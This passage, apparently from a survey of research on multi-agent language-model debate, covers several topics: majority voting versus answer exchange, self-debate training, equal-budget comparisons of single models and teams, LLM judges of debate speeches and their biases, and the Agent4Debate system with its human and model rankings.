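The 36.7% is the average for one generator, whereas each critic sees three answers. A critic that copied the most common answer would usually beat the average generator without assessing any reasoning. MADA-RL acknowledges that its method has not been tested against voting with the same inference compute, which is considerable, since the agents together write nearly 34,000 tokens per problem.

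### What voting does by itself

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made this comparison for untrained models. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the most common answer won. In other runs, the copies read one another's answers and revised their own before voting. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks. Its last column shows the best of the nine combinations of design and number of rounds.

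| Model | One copy | Vote without exchange | Best result with exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Exchange improved scores on some benchmarks. On professional medicine, Qwen reached 81.6% with exchange and 79.4% without it. But voting accounted for most of the gain over a single copy of the model, and extra rounds of exchange usually lowered the average score.

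To explain this, Choi and colleagues treat each copy's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. A copy gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After reading the other copies' answers, it adds one to an answer's count for every copy that gave that answer.

For example, suppose three copies start with a count of 3 for six primes and 2 for seven, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. Each then reads all three answers, including its own, and adds three to its total. On average 1.8 of the three answers will be six, so the expected new belief is

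(3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3) = 0.6.

If all three answered six, the belief rises to 75%, and if none did, it falls to 37.5%. Weighted by their probabilities, the rises and falls cancel, so the expected belief after a round equals the belief before it. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. In this model, therefore, no number of rounds makes a copy more likely, on average, to be right.

If three independent copies are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With five copies, it is right 68.3% of the time. If the three copies vote after one exchange, the majority is right 64.2% of the time, slightly less often than if they vote at once, because they now tend to be right or wrong together.

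The result depends on some strong assumptions:

- On average, a copy's peers have the same belief in the right answer as the copy itself. This holds for identical copies that all read one another, but it can fail for a weak model that reads a strong one.
- A copy treats each answer as one unit of evidence, whatever the reasoning behind it. The model therefore rules out from the start the possibility that a copy notices 15 is 3 times 5 and trusts that answer more.
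- Voting helps only if the right answer is the likeliest one. If each copy were right 40% of the time and the rest agreed on seven, a vote of three would be right only 35.2% of the time.

The second assumption matters most for critics, whose purpose is to spot the better argument. Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of their copies stayed nearly flat from round to round, which suggests that these untrained models rarely did so. On simple arithmetic, Qwen seems to have done even worse. Before the exchange, a single copy was right 81.4% of the time and a vote among copies was right 99.0% of the time. After three rounds of full exchange, the vote was right only 67.0% of the time, a larger fall than a neutral exchange would explain.

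Choi and colleagues then tried to steer the debate towards correct answers. Locking in any correct answer as soon as a copy gave it raised Qwen's average above 82%, but this requires the answer key. Two practical versions had copies keep or sometimes adopt the majority's answer. After two rounds of full exchange, these reached about 76.3%, recovering most of what the exchange had lost but falling just short of the plain vote.

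### Training a model on its own disagreements

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add the missing ability to the model. Besides counting answers, a copy now makes a "private critique" of what it has read and adds counts of its own. Let p be its present belief in the right answer, and suppose the critique is worth m counts, of which b go to the right answer on average. With S for the total of the old counts and n for the number of answers read, each counting once, the expected change in belief is

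(b − mp) / (S + m + n).

If the critique only repeats what the copy already believes, b equals mp and the copy's belief doesn't change. Suppose the critique in the primes example is worth two counts. Repeating the old belief would put 1.2 of them on six. If the copy instead puts 1.5 there, its belief in six rises by 0.3/10, from 60% to 63%. If bad arguments persuade it to put fewer than 1.2 there, its belief in six falls.

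This is close to true by definition, since a critique that favours the truth will raise belief in the truth. But the formula still shows what training has to improve. It also gives a reason to expect later rounds to help less. The counts accumulate, so each new critique moves the belief less, while the copies' answers grow more alike, so voting helps less.

The training uses one model, with no separate generators and critics. The model writes eight answers to each mathematics problem, and the procedure keeps only problems with both right and wrong answers. It then selects two answers, either at random or by taking one with the most common result and one with the second most common. The model receives the first as its own earlier answer and the second as another agent's, with instructions to find where they conflict, criticise the faulty steps, and change its answer if the other agent is right.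 A correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. The procedure trains the model on both the initial answers and the revised ones.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with the same reinforcement learning without the second step. Five copies of the model voted on answers to four mathematics benchmarks, exchanged answers once and voted again. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The self-debate pairs were chosen by how common their results were.

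| Base model | Training | First vote | Vote after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| | Self-debate | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| | Self-debate | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| | Self-debate | 56.7 | 61.6 |

The exchange changed the averages by less than a point after ordinary training, roughly as the martingale result predicts, but it helped all three models after self-debate training. Extra training compute doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B reached 55.8% after 125 steps of self-debate training, compared with 52.9% after 200 steps of ordinary training.

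Liu and colleagues also report how often answers changed in each direction during the exchange, which ACC-Collab's net scores don't show. Training made Qwen3-4B better at correcting itself without making it easier to talk out of right answers. The share of answers that went from wrong to right rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, and the share that went from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%.

On MATH500, an easier benchmark, Qwen3-4B still lost 1.1 points in the exchange after self-debate training, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary model. Its wrong first answers averaged 7,121 tokens and its right ones 2,227. Liu and colleagues suspect that long, mistaken reasoning dominated what the copies read, an effect much like length bias in a judge.

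Voting over separate answers from the trained Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0%, above the 61.6% from the exchange. Voting used 32 answers per problem on three of the benchmarks and four on MATH500, while the exchange used ten, and the testing set-up also differed. The comparison therefore isn't fair, but it leaves open whether the exchange is the best use of the extra computation.

### One model with the team's whole budget

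In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) set the same limit on thinking tokens for one model and for five kinds of team. Thinking tokens are those a model spends on reasoning before it answers, so prompts and final answers don't count. The questions, from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks, require several facts in a chain, such as a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. The models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of them trained for teamwork.

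In the debate design, two debaters answer the question. Each then criticises the other's answer and writes a better one, and an aggregator picks between the results. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps for successive workers. The table shows accuracy averaged over both benchmarks and all four models.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One model | Debate | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
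| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

Debate was the most consistent of the team designs, but a single model did better on average at every token limit except 100, which is too few for useful reasoning. Some gaps were much wider than average. With DeepSeek on MuSiQue and a limit of 1,000 tokens, for example, a single model scored 40.7% and debate scored 31.5%.

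At the higher limits, the comparison gives the teams an advantage, because Tran and Kiela equalised the number of thinking tokens each system was allowed to use, not the number it actually used. Under the 10,000-token limit, DeepSeek on MuSiQue used 724 thinking tokens alone and 2,506 in the debate, and was still more accurate alone. Gemini's limits are only approximately equal, because the limit its developers provide is a guide and not a strict cap.

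Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is an exception. Debate scored higher than the single model at every token limit from 500 up, with 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000. Much of that gap closed when Tran and Kiela told the single model to consider several readings of the question before answering, which raised its score to 45.5%. In a second exception, the sequential team did better than one model when 70% of Qwen3-30B's reasoning text was masked or replaced by random tokens before it answered. Tran and Kiela did not run this test on the debate design.

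Tran and Kiela explain the general pattern with a result from information theory. If Y is the right answer, C is everything one model can see, and M is the messages a team derives from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising can lose information but can't create it. This doesn't conflict with the claim that extra messages never harm an ideal reader, because that reader keeps its own information as well, while here the last model receives messages in place of the full context. Both results concern ideal readers, though. The question about primes already contains everything needed to answer it, yet a real model may still count 15. If a critic helps, it helps with mistakes of that kind, which the inequality doesn't cover.

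### Trained critics and contested motions

The equal-budget result leaves open whether trained critics help, because the critics in Tran and Kiela's debate design were only prompted, not trained. The prompt was also restrictive. Debaters and critics had to output only a final answer, so each critic saw the other side's answer without the reasoning, and the aggregator chose between two answers given without reasoning. Self-debate training works on the reasoning that this design leaves out. The result still raises the standard of proof for ACC-Collab and MADA-RL. Their gains would be more convincing if they were measured against a single model trained on the same problems and allowed as many tokens, either for one long attempt or for several attempts decided by a vote.

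There is much less evidence on contested motions. A majority vote over speeches is impossible because no two will be the same. Copies of a model could vote on the car ban, but the martingale calculation applies to any answer, right or wrong. On average, an exchange between them would therefore not change the model's lean, and a vote would magnify it.

The test closest to debating in this work is summarising news articles, which has no single right answer and is scored by overlap in wording with a reference summary. Choi and colleagues found little change in the score over three rounds. Liu and colleagues found that it fell with each round, from 36.0 to 34.7 to 32.9, even after self-debate training on mathematics. However, overlap in wording is a poor measure of whether a speech answers its opponents, and none of these experiments measured how well a system finds evidence or anticipates attacks,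 which a debating team also has to do.

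## One model as judge of debate speeches

When there is no answer key, rating a debate speech with a single model as judge takes the least compute. Panels of judges, or critics that assist a judge, are worth the extra compute only if they improve on this baseline.

### Reading a debate one speech at a time

A whole debate is long, and the value of a rebuttal depends on what it rebuts. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Debatrix*, therefore had a model work through the debate in order instead of reading the full transcript at once:

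1. The model reads the first speech and writes an analysis, which the program stores.
2. For each later speech, the model receives the new speech and its analyses of all the earlier ones, but not the earlier speeches themselves. It then writes another analysis.
3. After the last speech, the model turns the stored analyses into an assessment of the whole debate, comments on each debater and names a winner. Further calls to the model convert the comments into scores from 1 to 10.

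Debatrix does all this separately for argument, source (the use of evidence) and language. The model then receives the three assessments with their weights, 3 for argument and 2 each for source and language, and merges them into one verdict in words, without a formula that adds up the scores. Liang and colleagues describe the parts as agents, but every call goes to the same model and none of the parts argues with another, so Debatrix is still a single-model judge.

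The stored analyses save space but may omit claims that matter later. Suppose the first speaker for the car ban claims that shops lose no trade, and the analysis leaves this out. If the opponents fail to challenge the claim, the model can't detect that failure because it isn't given the first speech again.

Reading in this way requires the model to process more text than reading the transcript once. In an eight-speech debate, with analyses a sixth as long as the speeches, the model reads 1.75 times as much text for each dimension, or about seven times as much for the four dimensions that Debatrix uses for tournament debates.

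### Debatrix against the whole transcript

Liang and colleagues tested Debatrix on two sets of debates. The first contained 100 written debates from DebateArt, a website where users vote on the winner and moderators check the votes. The second contained 22 knockout debates from university championships, each with four teams. In 16 of these debates, two teams advanced, and naming either one counted as correct.

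For DebateArt, Liang and colleagues counted a win for the supporting side as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the opposing side as 1. They then calculated the root-mean-square error between the predicted and actual results and multiplied it by 100, so a perfect judge would score 0. The table gives this error when the model names the winner directly. All versions use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) unless marked GPT-4.

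| Version | DebateArt error | Tournament debates finished | Tournament winners right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, ChatGPT | 51.2 | 13.6% | 0% |
| Whole transcript, GPT-4 | 46.6 | 100% | 34.8% |
| Speech by speech, dimensions together | 48.7 | 100% | 30.3% |
| Separate dimensions, whole transcript | 45.0 | 36.4% | 12.1% |
| Separate dimensions, speech by speech, rereading earlier speeches in full | 44.0 | 66.7% | 36.4% |
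| Debatrix | 41.8 | 100% | 51.5% |

Debatrix did best on both sets, even though it used a weaker model than GPT-4. For comparison, calling every DebateArt debate a tie would give an error of 48.2, which is lower than ChatGPT's error when given the whole transcript. A wrong winner counts four times as much as a mistaken tie on this measure, so a judge that always names a winner has to be right about three times in four to beat the all-tie strategy. Debatrix beats it on the overall result but not on argument, the dimension that mattered most to the voters. Its error on argument was 47.7, while calling only ties would give 47.2.

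In the tournament debates, GPT-4 was right less often than a random pick, which would be right 43% of the time. Always naming the team that opened for the opposition would be right 73% of the time, although nobody could have known this beforehand. With only 22 debates, even the gap between Debatrix and GPT-4 is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Much of Debatrix's advantage over the other ChatGPT versions came from fitting the debate into the model's limited context window. The version that reread earlier speeches in full finished 44 of its 66 attempts and named a winning team in 24 of them, or 55%. Debatrix finished all 66 and was right in 34, or 52%. The debates that fitted may have been easier, so these results don't show that rereading is better, but they give little reason to think the summaries improved the judging itself. Newer models can read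 much longer texts, which removes part of the reason for using summaries.

The full transcripts fit in GPT-4's context window, but it failed in a different way. In all 66 attempts it chose one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, and in 56 it chose the team that spoke last. That team had won only six of the 22 debates. Liang and colleagues suggest that the last speaker seems more convincing because nobody answers the speech. GPT-4 may instead have given more weight to whatever came last in the prompt. Because the speaking order was fixed, these debates can't show which explanation is right. Liang and colleagues also tested 25 debates translated from Catalan, in which the side that spoke first also spoke last. GPT-4 did better than Debatrix on these, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.66 against 0.59. All 25 debates were on the same motion, so the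 result is only suggestive.

A model can also reach the correct verdict for bad reasons. In a debate on whether the existence of God is impossible, Debatrix picked the same winner as the voters, but its analysis credited him with using "appeals to authority" to add credibility after he cited Elon Musk in support of the idea that the universe is a simulation. A trained human judge would probably have counted this against him. Liang and colleagues' test, PanelBench, marks only the verdict, so it did not penalise Debatrix for this reasoning. Zhang and colleagues later used Debatrix alongside human reviewers to rank Agent4Debate.

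### Project Debater's speeches and their human ratings

Rating each speech in a debate gives researchers more to compare than recording only the winner. The largest set of such ratings comes from tests of Project Debater, IBM's debating system. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system searched some 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, added general arguments that people had written in advance, and arranged the material using a template.

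In its public debut in 2019, Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. The winner was whoever drew more of the audience to their side. Because 79% of the audience already agreed with Project Debater's side before the debate, it could win over at most 21%, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. An audience vote of this kind is a poor measure of how good the speeches were.

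For a steadier measure, Slonim and colleagues chose 78 motions and collected up to nine opening speeches on each. The speeches came from expert debaters, Project Debater, GPT-2 (an early language model), a summarising program, and collections of arguments that people had written or checked. Fifteen people read each speech without knowing its source and rated their agreement that it was "a good opening speech for supporting the topic", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Project Debater scored well above the other automatic systems and a little below the experts.

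The raters were crowd workers who had done well on earlier tasks, not tournament judges, and Slonim and colleagues asked them to imagine themselves in the audience. A model that matches their ratings agrees with careful lay readers, who may reward things that a trained adjudicator would not.

### Two ways to agree with people

Debate Speech Evaluation, a benchmark from 2025, uses over 600 of these speeches to test 23 language models. It replaces one of the human annotators with a model and measures how well the model's ratings agree with those of the other annotators. The results depend on which of the benchmark's two measures of agreement is used.

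Weighted kappa compares the scores themselves. The ordinary version, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by luck, given how often each uses each rating. If two raters agree on 70% of speeches and luck would give 50%, kappa is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. On a scale from 1 to 5, though, this treats a 4 against a 5 as badly as a 1 against a 5. The weighted version makes larger gaps count for more. With squared gaps, a common choice, it is

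κ_w = 1 − G / Gₑ,

where G is the average squared gap between the two raters' scores for the same speech, and Gₑ is the average after pairing every score from one rater with every score from the other.

Kendall's tau-C ignores the size of the scores and looks at the order. For every pair of speeches, it checks whether both raters put the same one ahead. If C pairs are in the same order and D are in opposite orders, then

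τ_c = 2m(C − D) / (n²(m − 1)),

where n is the number of speeches and m is the number of different scores used by whichever rater uses fewer. A pair that either rater scores equally counts for neither side. The m allows for raters who use different numbers of scores, as happens when one set of ratings is an average of many people's and the other is a whole number from 1 to 5.

Say a person and two judges rate three speeches on the car ban:

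| Speech | Person | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Judge A ranks the speeches in the same order as the person, so its tau-C is 1. But its scores are all two points too low, so G is 4, Gₑ is about 5.33, and weighted kappa is only 0.25. Judge B swaps the first two speeches, so two pairs agree and one doesn't, and its tau-C is 0.33. But its scores are closer to the person's, and its weighted kappa is higher, at 0.5.

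Judge A would do for choosing the best of several speeches, but it would be a bad choice for deciding whether a speech is good enough to use or for comparing its scores with human ratings of other speeches. This difference between ranking and scoring is common among model judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 of them and found that 36 correlated strongly with human ratings (0.80 or higher), but only 27 also passed a kappa-based test of human-like scoring.

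### How the models rated the speeches

On the speech benchmark, the larger models came close to individual annotators in some respects, and smaller ones did less well. But the larger models' overall pattern of judging still differed substantially from that of people.

These two findings can both be true because replacing one annotator is a fairly easy test. People disagree a good deal about speeches, so a model can fit in among fifteen of them. Its overall pattern of judgments can still differ from theirs, because averaging partly cancels people's errors but not a model's consistent leanings.

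The benchmark also included speeches written by GPT-4.1, and the ratings suggest that such a model may write opening speeches as well as the human experts. This is plausible, since GPT-4.1 writes far better than the systems Slonim and colleagues compared. But a judge's biases are also likely to matter most in this comparison, because the experts delivered their speeches aloud, and a transcript of speech usually looks less tidy than text written to be read.

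*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models on pairs of answers with the same content, one with formatting such as headings or lists and one in plain prose. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always prefers the formatted version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. These results are a reason to take the possibility of such a bias seriously, but Soumik did not test debate speeches, so it is unknown whether formatting raised GPT-4.1's ratings. Stripping the formatting from every speech before rating it would be an easy precaution, although differences in sentence structure would remain.

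### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

Developers have since replaced the models scored in 2024 and 2025. The best evidence on more recent judges is an audit from June 2026. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 541,000 judgments.

The audit distinguishes three measures that reports on judge models often treat as one. Agreement is how often the judge's verdict matches a human label. Consistency is how often the judge gives the same verdict when it rereads the same material. Bias is how much the verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as which answer comes first.

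A consistent judge is statistically reliable, but its verdicts may not be valid, which would require them to measure what they are supposed to measure. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. The table illustrates this difference with results from JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons in which one answer is objectively better. A consistency of 1 means that the judge always repeats its verdict, and the next column gives the share of verdicts that changed when Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers.

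| Judge | Consistency | Verdicts changed by swapping | Kappa with correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.891 | 18.1% | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 0.606 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro are equally consistent, but one is right far more often than the other. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word each time, so repeated readings should give similar results regardless of how good the judgment is.

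Newer judges are clearly better when there is a right answer. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences between chatbot answers, the same three models scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457, and no judge in the audit scored above 0.511. People's preferences differ, which limits how high any judge can score on this kind of task. Rating a speech for the car ban is closer to judging preferences than to checking answers, so the progress on JudgeBench may not have carried over to judging debates.

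The choice of test also matters when picking a judge. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which measures how well a model judges correctness. A researcher who chose it for its MT-Bench rank would have one of the worst judges of correctness, and replacing the judge could change which debating system appears to win.

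Norman and colleagues also argue that raw agreement badly overstates how good judges are. On MT-Bench, judges matched the human label on about 80 to 85% of comparisons, yet kappa was around 0.45. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which seems only partly right. If chance agreement were one in three, given three possible verdicts (A, B or tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The agreement figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. Much of the gap may therefore come from judges naming a winner where people saw none, which would be a real weakness in judging close debates but is different from guessing.

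Across the audit's 21 judges, the correlation between an answer's extra length and its winning was below 0.011. Soumik measured length bias more directly, by expanding an answer to nearly three times its length and asking the judge to compare the two versions. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the longer version, with scores of 0.44 and 0.40 on the same scale as for formatting, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. All three models are also in the audit, so a weak correlation across ordinary answers evidently doesn't rule out a strong response to padding. This matters when a judge's verdicts serve as a training reward.

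The results for position bias also conflict, but in the other direction. Soumik found almost none in any of his five judges, while Norman and colleagues found a good deal in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both studies tested. Soumik used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Norman and colleagues used different answers, so a leaning towards one position had more chance to affect the verdict.

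Some judging errors can be reduced without changing the model. Soumik had judges score each answer on five criteria, reason step by step, and then repeat the process with the order of the answers swapped, calling a tie if the two verdicts differed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Debatrix similarly judges debates on separate dimensions. Swapping the order is harder with a whole debate, though it would have caught errors like GPT-4's preference for the last speaker.

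Agreement among several judges does not show that they are right either. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) had leading models rate responses in debates that draw on retrieved evidence. The judges often agreed strongly, partly because some came from the same model family, but accuracy estimates based on their consensus did not reliably match the official scores. The gap was largest for quality ratings.

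The audit is also limited as evidence about debate because it contains no debate speeches, uses a single prompt for comparing pairs of answers, and switches off or restricts the extended reasoning that several of the newer models would normally do before answering. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could change the results. Running current judges with reasoning on the Project Debater speeches, and on padded and reformatted copies of them, would give more direct evidence about how they judge debate.

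## Agent4Debate: a four-agent debate team

Agent4Debate divides the work of one debating side among four agents, all the same language model with different prompts. Zhang and colleagues had both Debatrix, a model judge, and experienced human judges assess its debates. The results are therefore evidence on whether a team argues better than one model and whether a model judge and people agree about who won.

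### How the team writes a speech

In one debate that Zhang and colleagues published, two Agent4Debate teams argue over whether developed countries should impose a tax on fatty foods. The team supporting the tax runs on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the team opposing it runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Each team starts with its Searcher, which breaks the motion into narrower queries, runs them through a search engine and organises the results. The supporting side's Searcher might look up obesity rates, the cost of treating heart disease and what happened in Denmark, which introduced such a tax and then abolished it. The results form a knowledge base that all four agents can consult for the rest of the debate.

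The Analyzer turns the material into a plan. For the constructive speech, it defines the terms, such as whether the tax covers cheese, proposes a standard for judging the motion, such as public health, and sets out the main arguments with their evidence. The Writer expands the plan into a speech and asks the Searcher for more if the knowledge base lacks something the plan needs. The draft then goes back and forth between the Writer and the Reviewer until the Reviewer approves it.

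For the rebuttal, the Analyzer compares the two sides' definitions and standards and suggests ways to attack the differences. If the opponents argue that the tax would fall hardest on poor households, it might suggest replying that those households also suffer most from diseases linked to obesity. The Searcher now searches only when the Writer asks it to. The Reviewer also looks for contradictions with the team's own case, such as promising that the tax would make people give up fatty food and then claiming that it would raise a steady income for hospitals.

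In the summary, the Analyzer adds advice about values, which in this debate might set the freedom to choose what to eat against the duty to protect people's health. The Reviewer also assesses the depth of the speech.

The table gives the average number of turns that each agent took per speech.

| Stage | Searcher | Analyzer | Writer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
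| Rebuttal | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Summary | 1.3 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

If the last review of each speech is an approval, the Reviewer sends a constructive speech back slightly more than once on average, and a summary almost twice. So this untrained critic doesn't approve everything it reads, whereas the untrained critics in ACC-Collab tended to. But the counts don't show that its objections are sound, because a Reviewer that always asked for one or two revisions before approving would produce similar counts.

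The four agents together produce about 8,800 tokens per speech, nearly eleven times as many as the Writer produces in one turn. This total is each agent's average tokens per turn multiplied by its average number of turns. An average turn is about 2,180 tokens for the Searcher, 800 for the Analyzer, 810 for the Writer and 420 for the Reviewer.

### The team against one model with a search engine

Zhang and colleagues compared the team with a single model arguing alone, using the benchmark system from AI-Debater 2024, a competition for debating systems. The single model had the same search engine as the team and separate prompts for each stage, which makes it a stronger opponent than a model without search.

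The two systems debated each other 20 times on five motions, each arguing for and against equally often. Debatrix, this time running on GPT-4o-mini, judged every debate three times. A win earned one point and a tie half a point, so the two systems' average scores per debate add up to 3.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both sides, the team beat the single model by 2.62 to 0.38 overall. It won by 2.83 to 0.17 on source, 2.52 to 0.48 on argument and 1.76 to 1.24 on language. With DeepSeek-Chat on both sides, the overall score was 2.77 to 0.23. The two sides share three points, so the single model would have scored more against a weaker opponent. Zhang and colleagues describe the Claude result as an improvement from 0.38 to 2.62, as though the single model had been tested separately.

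The team took 87% of the points, too many to attribute to luck. Three readings of the same debate will often agree, so it is safer to count each debate once, which gives 20 results instead of 60. Even then, if the two systems were equally good, the team would lead by 17 to 3 or better in fewer than two in a thousand such tests.

The reason for the team's success is less clear. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many tokens the single model used or how long its speeches were, so extra computation or length bias could explain the result. They also suggest that larger models gain more from the team, but the two overall scores differ by only 0.15, or three points out of 60.

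### What each agent contributes

To find out which agents matter, Zhang and colleagues removed one at a time and had the reduced team debate the full team. They always kept the Writer because it produces the speeches. The setup was otherwise the same, with each reduced team debating 20 times across five motions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both sides and Debatrix as judge. The full team's score comes first in each cell.

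| Agent removed | Overall | Source | Argument | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 2.12–0.88 | 2.79–0.21 | 2.01–0.99 | 1.54–1.46 |
| Analyzer | 1.76–1.24 | 1.83–1.17 | 1.79–1.21 | 1.50–1.50 |
| Reviewer | 1.93–1.07 | 1.74–1.26 | 2.13–0.87 | 1.67–1.33 |

A larger lead for the full team over a team missing one agent means that agent contributed more. By this measure, the Searcher contributes most, followed by the Reviewer and then the Analyzer.

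The scores of 2.12, 1.93 and 1.76 all belong to the full team, against three different opponents. Its lowest score, 1.76, came against the team without an Analyzer, which was therefore the strongest opponent. It scored 1.93 against the team without a Reviewer, which suggests that losing the Reviewer hurts a team more than losing the Analyzer. Zhang and colleagues instead treat 2.12 as the full team's normal score and write that removing the Analyzer lowers it to 1.76, while removing the Reviewer lowers it only to 1.93, which makes the Analyzer look more important.

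Removing the Reviewer, the team's critic, hurt its results on argument more than removing the Searcher did. This makes sense because the Reviewer's job includes checking the structure of the case and looking for contradictions. The evidence is weak, though. If each debate counts once, the full team beat the team without a Reviewer by about 13 to 7 overall. If the two teams were equally good, the full team would still lead by at least that much about 13% of the time. A test in which the Writer revised just as often, but without comments, would separate the effect of the criticism from that of the extra drafts.

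The Searcher has a much larger effect on the source score, partly because Debatrix uses that score to judge evidence, and a speech that cites nothing will naturally lose on it. The Searcher was mainly meant to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts. None of these tests counted false claims, so a team that attached real-looking references to wrong figures could have scored just as well.

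The two experiments can also be compared, because the full Claude team was the opponent in both. The single model, which had a search engine, scored 0.38 points against it, while the team without a Searcher scored 0.88. Planning and redrafting may therefore help more than access to search, at least with this judge.

### The Competitive Debate Arena

Both experiments relied on Debatrix alone. For a larger test, Zhang and colleagues set up the Competitive Debate Arena, with 200 debates in Chinese on 66 motions from major Chinese-language tournaments. They randomly paired seven Agent4Debate teams running on different models, two single models with search, and a group of ten human debaters, who count as one participant in the ranking.

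The human debaters had two to four years of team training and one to three days to prepare for each motion. They knew they were debating against AI. They spoke aloud, speech-recognition software transcribed their speeches, and they read the models' speeches as text.

Debatrix judged each debate three times, as before. Three people who had coached university teams also judged each debate independently, voting for a win, a loss or a tie. None of them had helped develop the system, and their only instruction was that both sides had an equal burden of proof.

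### Turning results into a ranking

Counting wins would be unfair when some participants meet stronger opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each participant an ability γ and setting the probability that A beats B at

P(A > B) = e^(γ_A) / (e^(γ_A) + e^(γ_B)).

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the two abilities. If A's ability is 0.5 higher than B's, A should win e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1), or about 62%, of their debates. Fitting the model means finding the abilities that make the observed results most likely, so a win against a strong opponent raises a participant's estimated ability more than a win against a weak one.

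Zhang and colleagues add a weight to each debate, based on the scores s that the two sides received from the three readings or the three judges:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−|s_A − s_B|)).

A 3–0 result gets a weight of 0.95 and a 2–1 result a weight of 0.73. The ranking uses the abilities that maximise

L = ∏ P(A_i > B_i)^(w_i),

where A_i is the winner of debate i and B_i the loser. A unanimous verdict therefore counts about 1.3 times as much as a split one.

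Zhang and colleagues report the rankings in Elo points but do not give the formula for converting abilities into points. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In the human judges' ranking, the Gemini 1.5 Pro team leads the human debaters by 34 points. If the chess scale applies, the team's odds of winning are 10^(34/400), or about 1.22 to 1, so it should win about 55% of the time.

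The two rankings are as follows, with each participant's place in brackets:

| Participant | Debatrix ranking | Human judges' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro team | 1034 (1) | 1041 (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet team | 1033 (2) | 1031 (2) |
| Qwen2-72B team | 1023 (3) | 1000 (6) |
| GPT-4o team | 1022 (4) | 1029 (3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash team | 1012 (5) | 1000 (5) |
| GLM-4-Air team | 1012 (6) | 972 (8) |
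| DeepSeek-Chat team | 1004 (7) | 972 (9) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 982 (8) | 991 (7) |
| Human debaters | 978 (9) | 1006 (4) |
| DeepSeek-Chat alone | 954 (10) | 963 (10) |

These figures come from Zhang and colleagues' tables, which do not quite match their text. The text ranks the humans eighth under Debatrix and gives the top score as 1044.18, while the tables rank them ninth and give 1034.15. Neither discrepancy changes much, although ninth place means the humans finished behind a single model as well as all seven teams.

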